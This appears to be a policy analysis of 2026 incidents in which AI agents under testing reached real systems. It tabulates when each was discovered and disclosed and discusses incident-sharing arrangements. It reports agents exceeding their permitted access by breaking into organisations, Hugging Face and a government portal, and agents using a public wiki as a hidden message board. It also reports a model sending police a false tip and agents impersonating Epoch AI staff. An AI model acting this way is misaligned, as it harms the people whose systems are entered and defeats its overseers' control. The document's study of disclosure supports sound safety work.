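In each of these cases, AI agents acted on real systems or websites in ways that nobody had intended.

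| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester learned of it | When those affected learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | – | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents use a German-language wiki as a message board | May | Apparently months before September | – | Early September |
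| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | About 10 August | 10 September | September |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| OpenAI models enter a real website during an outside firm's test | – | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| A Meta model enters another company's system | – | Late July | – | 5 August |
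| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute target real people and projects | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, by 4 August | 4 August |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | 19 in August 2025 (or 2026), one in May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | October | – | – | Autumn |

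Most of the dates come from the organisations involved. The Hugging Face dates are from OpenAI's August technical report, and those for the UK institute's tests are from AISI's *Incident Report*. Meta made its statement on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Some of the other dates are less certain. Fischer and Presta wrote that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, which would mean it found the breach around 10 August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a State Department official dated 19 of the visa forms to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all of them in 2026. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says only that OpenAI seems to have known about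 the wiki for many months.

In the last case, the affected party published the account. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, described three events in October in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff. They happened during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents reached no private data.

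### Delay in finding and delay in telling

A developer has to find an incident and decide to disclose it before it can tell the victim. Legal deadlines mostly reduce the delay between finding an incident and disclosing it. Sharing might help developers find incidents sooner, because a developer that hears about a competitor's incident knows what to look for in its own records.

| Incident | Days to find it | Days from finding it to telling those affected | Days from finding it to the public learning of it |
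|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, earliest of the three organisations | 85 to 114 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini | About 60 to 90 | – | About 50 |
| Medicare portal | About 53 | About 31 | – |
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| UK institute's tests | 3 | 7 at most | 7 |
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 11 |
| Visa form of May 2026 | About 120 to 150 | About 10 | About 11 |

Discovering an incident usually took much longer than reporting it. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay by only six days. The same rule would have helped the Australian government more, because it learned of its incident after 84 days and would have been told roughly four weeks sooner.

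SAFE's draft sets deadlines of four business days for a confidential report and 30 days for a preliminary public one. If these run from discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI both published by the time a confidential report would have been due. Anthropic found its three break-ins on Friday 24 July and published them on Thursday 30 July, the fourth business day. OpenAI learned of the incident in the outside firm's test on Wednesday 29 July and published on Tuesday 4 August, also the fourth business day.

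Google would have missed the 30-day deadline by almost three weeks. The draft also requires telling the victim as soon as possible, and it would be hard to argue that OpenAI did so when it stayed silent about the Medicare portal for a month. So SAFE's deadlines would have changed little for the incidents that developers chose to publish, but quite a lot for these two.

The figures probably understate how long incidents stay hidden, because the table includes only incidents that someone has found and made public. By the autumn, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' misconduct and was still working through its records, according to thezvi's *What Also Happened*. The same post cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents between them. Many of these may turn out to be trivial, but some will have happened long before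 anyone looks at them.

### Whether one disclosure led others to search

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led to at least one search, the review at Anthropic. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day and found all three break-ins on the second. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, so without a search the break-ins could easily have stayed unknown for much longer.

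Anthropic then reported the Claude models' break-ins on 27 July to Irregular, the Israeli company that had set up the tests in which they occurred. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about similar conduct by OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its notice of 4 August. Irregular told all the affected laboratories, including Google and Meta, in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Within about ten days of OpenAI's announcement, three competitors knew about break-ins they had missed, and OpenAI knew about another of its own.

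Anthropic started its review with cybersecurity tests, then extended it to a much wider range of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. PJ Media quotes the company as saying that this review turned up most of the cases it disclosed in October. Those cases, which included the visa forms and the police tip, were much less serious than the break-ins. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access during testing as a result.

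This is good evidence that a disclosure can shorten the time it takes to find incidents. But it is only one chain of events, and two other warnings that summer had less effect.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion and said that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills at the time. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigation began only after an internal alert on 19 July, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face.

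The two companies compared details on 20 July and connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had left behind, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it already had that name on 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted it, a direct exchange between the two security teams could have identified the agents three days sooner.

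The other warning was OpenAI's own announcement. Four days later, on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test with open internet access. AISI almost certainly knew about the Hugging Face case, which had been widely reported. It later admitted that it had accepted the risks of internet access for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. It caught its agents after three days through general security monitoring, contained the incident within about an hour and started an audit of its past tests.

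AISI might have thought that OpenAI's case didn't apply, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed system and AISI was opening its system on purpose. The Claude models got access in a third way, through a connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew was open. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that treating the three cases as one would lead to the wrong remedies. But Anthropic could still benefit from hearing about OpenAI's case without having the same fault, because it only needed a reason to check whether its own test agents had reached real systems.

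### The evaluator the developers shared

In one of Irregular's test scenarios, the model had to attack a fictional company, but the name Irregular had invented belonged to a real website. Irregular had checked the name beforehand and missed the match. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, all later public disclosures concern the same underlying issue that a customer first disclosed on 30 July.

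The announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were therefore much less independent than four sets of headlines suggested, although two of Anthropic's three incidents came from other scenarios. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't belong in this group. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) connects Irregular with the break-in, but OpenAI says that its incidents with outside testers were separate from it.

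#### Whether an earlier warning was possible

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, so the companies could not have warned each other about it before then. Pooling their records might still have exposed the fault sooner. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a developer that read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one incident. If four developers each read 1,000 and compared notes, they would have about a 33% chance. Irregular was best placed to notice because it ran the tests for all four.

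OpenAI could have given a different kind of warning, about the unexpected internet access that one of its teams saw in late May. It had another chance on 27 June, when responders traced a security alert to agents using the improvised message board during a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

Anthropic found its break-ins three days after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had told its competitors about the June alert on the day it happened, and Anthropic had reacted just as fast, Anthropic would have found them on 30 June instead of 24 July. With a warning on 26 May, it would have found them eight weeks before it did. Either warning would have come too late to stop the break-ins that began in April, and probably too late to stop Gemini's in May, but the victims could have repaired their systems sooner.

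This estimate is optimistic. A private note about a near miss is less likely to make a company search its old test runs than news that a competitor's agents have broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders also didn't think the June episode serious enough to interrupt a test, so it is hard to imagine them telling Anthropic about it.

The people who saw the warning signs didn't recognise them as something to report, much like the hospital staff who leave most harm to patients out of incident reports. Fear of lawsuits or competitors doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Insulating a sharing body from politics and commerce wouldn't have helped people recognise the signs. A short list of reportable near misses might have, if it included any case of an agent reaching the internet from a test meant to be closed.

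#### Four responses to the same problem

By the end of July, all four developers knew that their models had entered real systems during Irregular's tests. They made different choices about telling the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account six days after learning of the problem. Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and wouldn't tell NPR (2026) more about what its model had done. Google said nothing publicly for about 50 days. The Irish Times reports that Google saw no need to go public because its models had not damaged the companies. Google notified the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

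Google's silence probably did little harm to the other affected developers, since Irregular had already told them. It mattered more to people outside that group, such as legislators deciding what to require and developers that use other evaluators. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter calling for federal testing standards and an obligation to disclose incidents in tests of advanced models. Google's case was still secret while Congress was considering what such an obligation should cover.

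Irregular delayed its public account until the relevant customers had commented. That is normal for a company with confidential clients, and Irregular passed on the private warnings quickly. But an evaluator depends on developers for its income, so it can't easily publish what they would prefer to keep quiet. Irregular wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate after an incident. It also recommends agreeing in advance on how to share sensitive evidence, such as the full records of a model's actions.

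### The Frontier Model Forum's part

All four developers had signed the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. Anthropic, Irregular, AISI and OpenAI (in its notice of 4 August) have each explained how they learned of these incidents or told others about them, and none mentioned the Forum. This is only weak evidence that the Forum played no part, because its exchanges are confidential and a member might well leave them out of a public statement.

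On 24 July Anthropic knew that its models had entered real systems during tests by an evaluator that OpenAI, Google and Meta also used. OpenAI says it learned about its own case five days later, from Irregular. If Anthropic had sent the other members even a one-line warning through the Forum that day, OpenAI could have started searching before the weekend. Anthropic may have sent one, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did. It may also have wanted to tell the victims first, which would be a good reason for a short delay.

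The Forum would have been an awkward route for this warning anyway. Irregular knew which developers had used the faulty scenario, but it isn't a member of the Forum. OpenAI said in its August notice that it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to discuss safer testing. Of these groups, the Forum's exchange covers only the laboratories.

OpenAI did share a great deal with outsiders it chose. It gave Redwood Research and METR, the two groups that reviewed the Hugging Face case, more than a thousand complete records of what its agents had done. METR took no payment for the review but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 (METR, 2026). The review did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents in training or its handling of the investigation. Competitors had to rely on the published findings.

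A developer will evidently hand over raw evidence when it picks the recipients and can agree on the limits. A sharing body's analysts might get similar access on similar terms, but they would also have to let the developer decide which questions they may ask.

### Filings, commitments and outside observers

The incidents in the table come from a handful of developers. A broader study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* of 307 AI incidents found that companies had disclosed seven of them, about 2%, in their filings. Filings are mainly for investors, and a company may reasonably consider an incident too small to affect its finances, so the result doesn't measure what companies tell one another. It does suggest that people who rely on existing corporate disclosure will miss nearly all AI incidents.

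Written commitments can also be a poor guide to what a company will do. Eight months after the Future of Life Institute rated developers and found no incident-reporting framework at Anthropic, the company searched its records and published what it found within a week. One case can't show that ratings are useless, and the institute was looking at notices to governments, which are easier to check than promises to share with competitors. Outsiders can score a promise to share, but if the exchange is confidential, they can't see whether the company keeps it.

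Some agent activity becomes public without any developer's help. Transluce, a research group, publishes examples that people find on the public internet. On 14 October, one of its volunteers described agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that had tried to get around websites' restrictions during public benchmark tests, apparently without success. Another post that day described a series of unusual newspaper searches, but its author couldn't tell which model was responsible or who was running it, according to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*.

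None of those three models comes from a member of the Forum. Their developers may not have run the benchmarks themselves, and if they didn't, they might have no record of what their models did. An exchange limited to leading developers would learn about such cases only if an outsider like Transluce had a way to report them.
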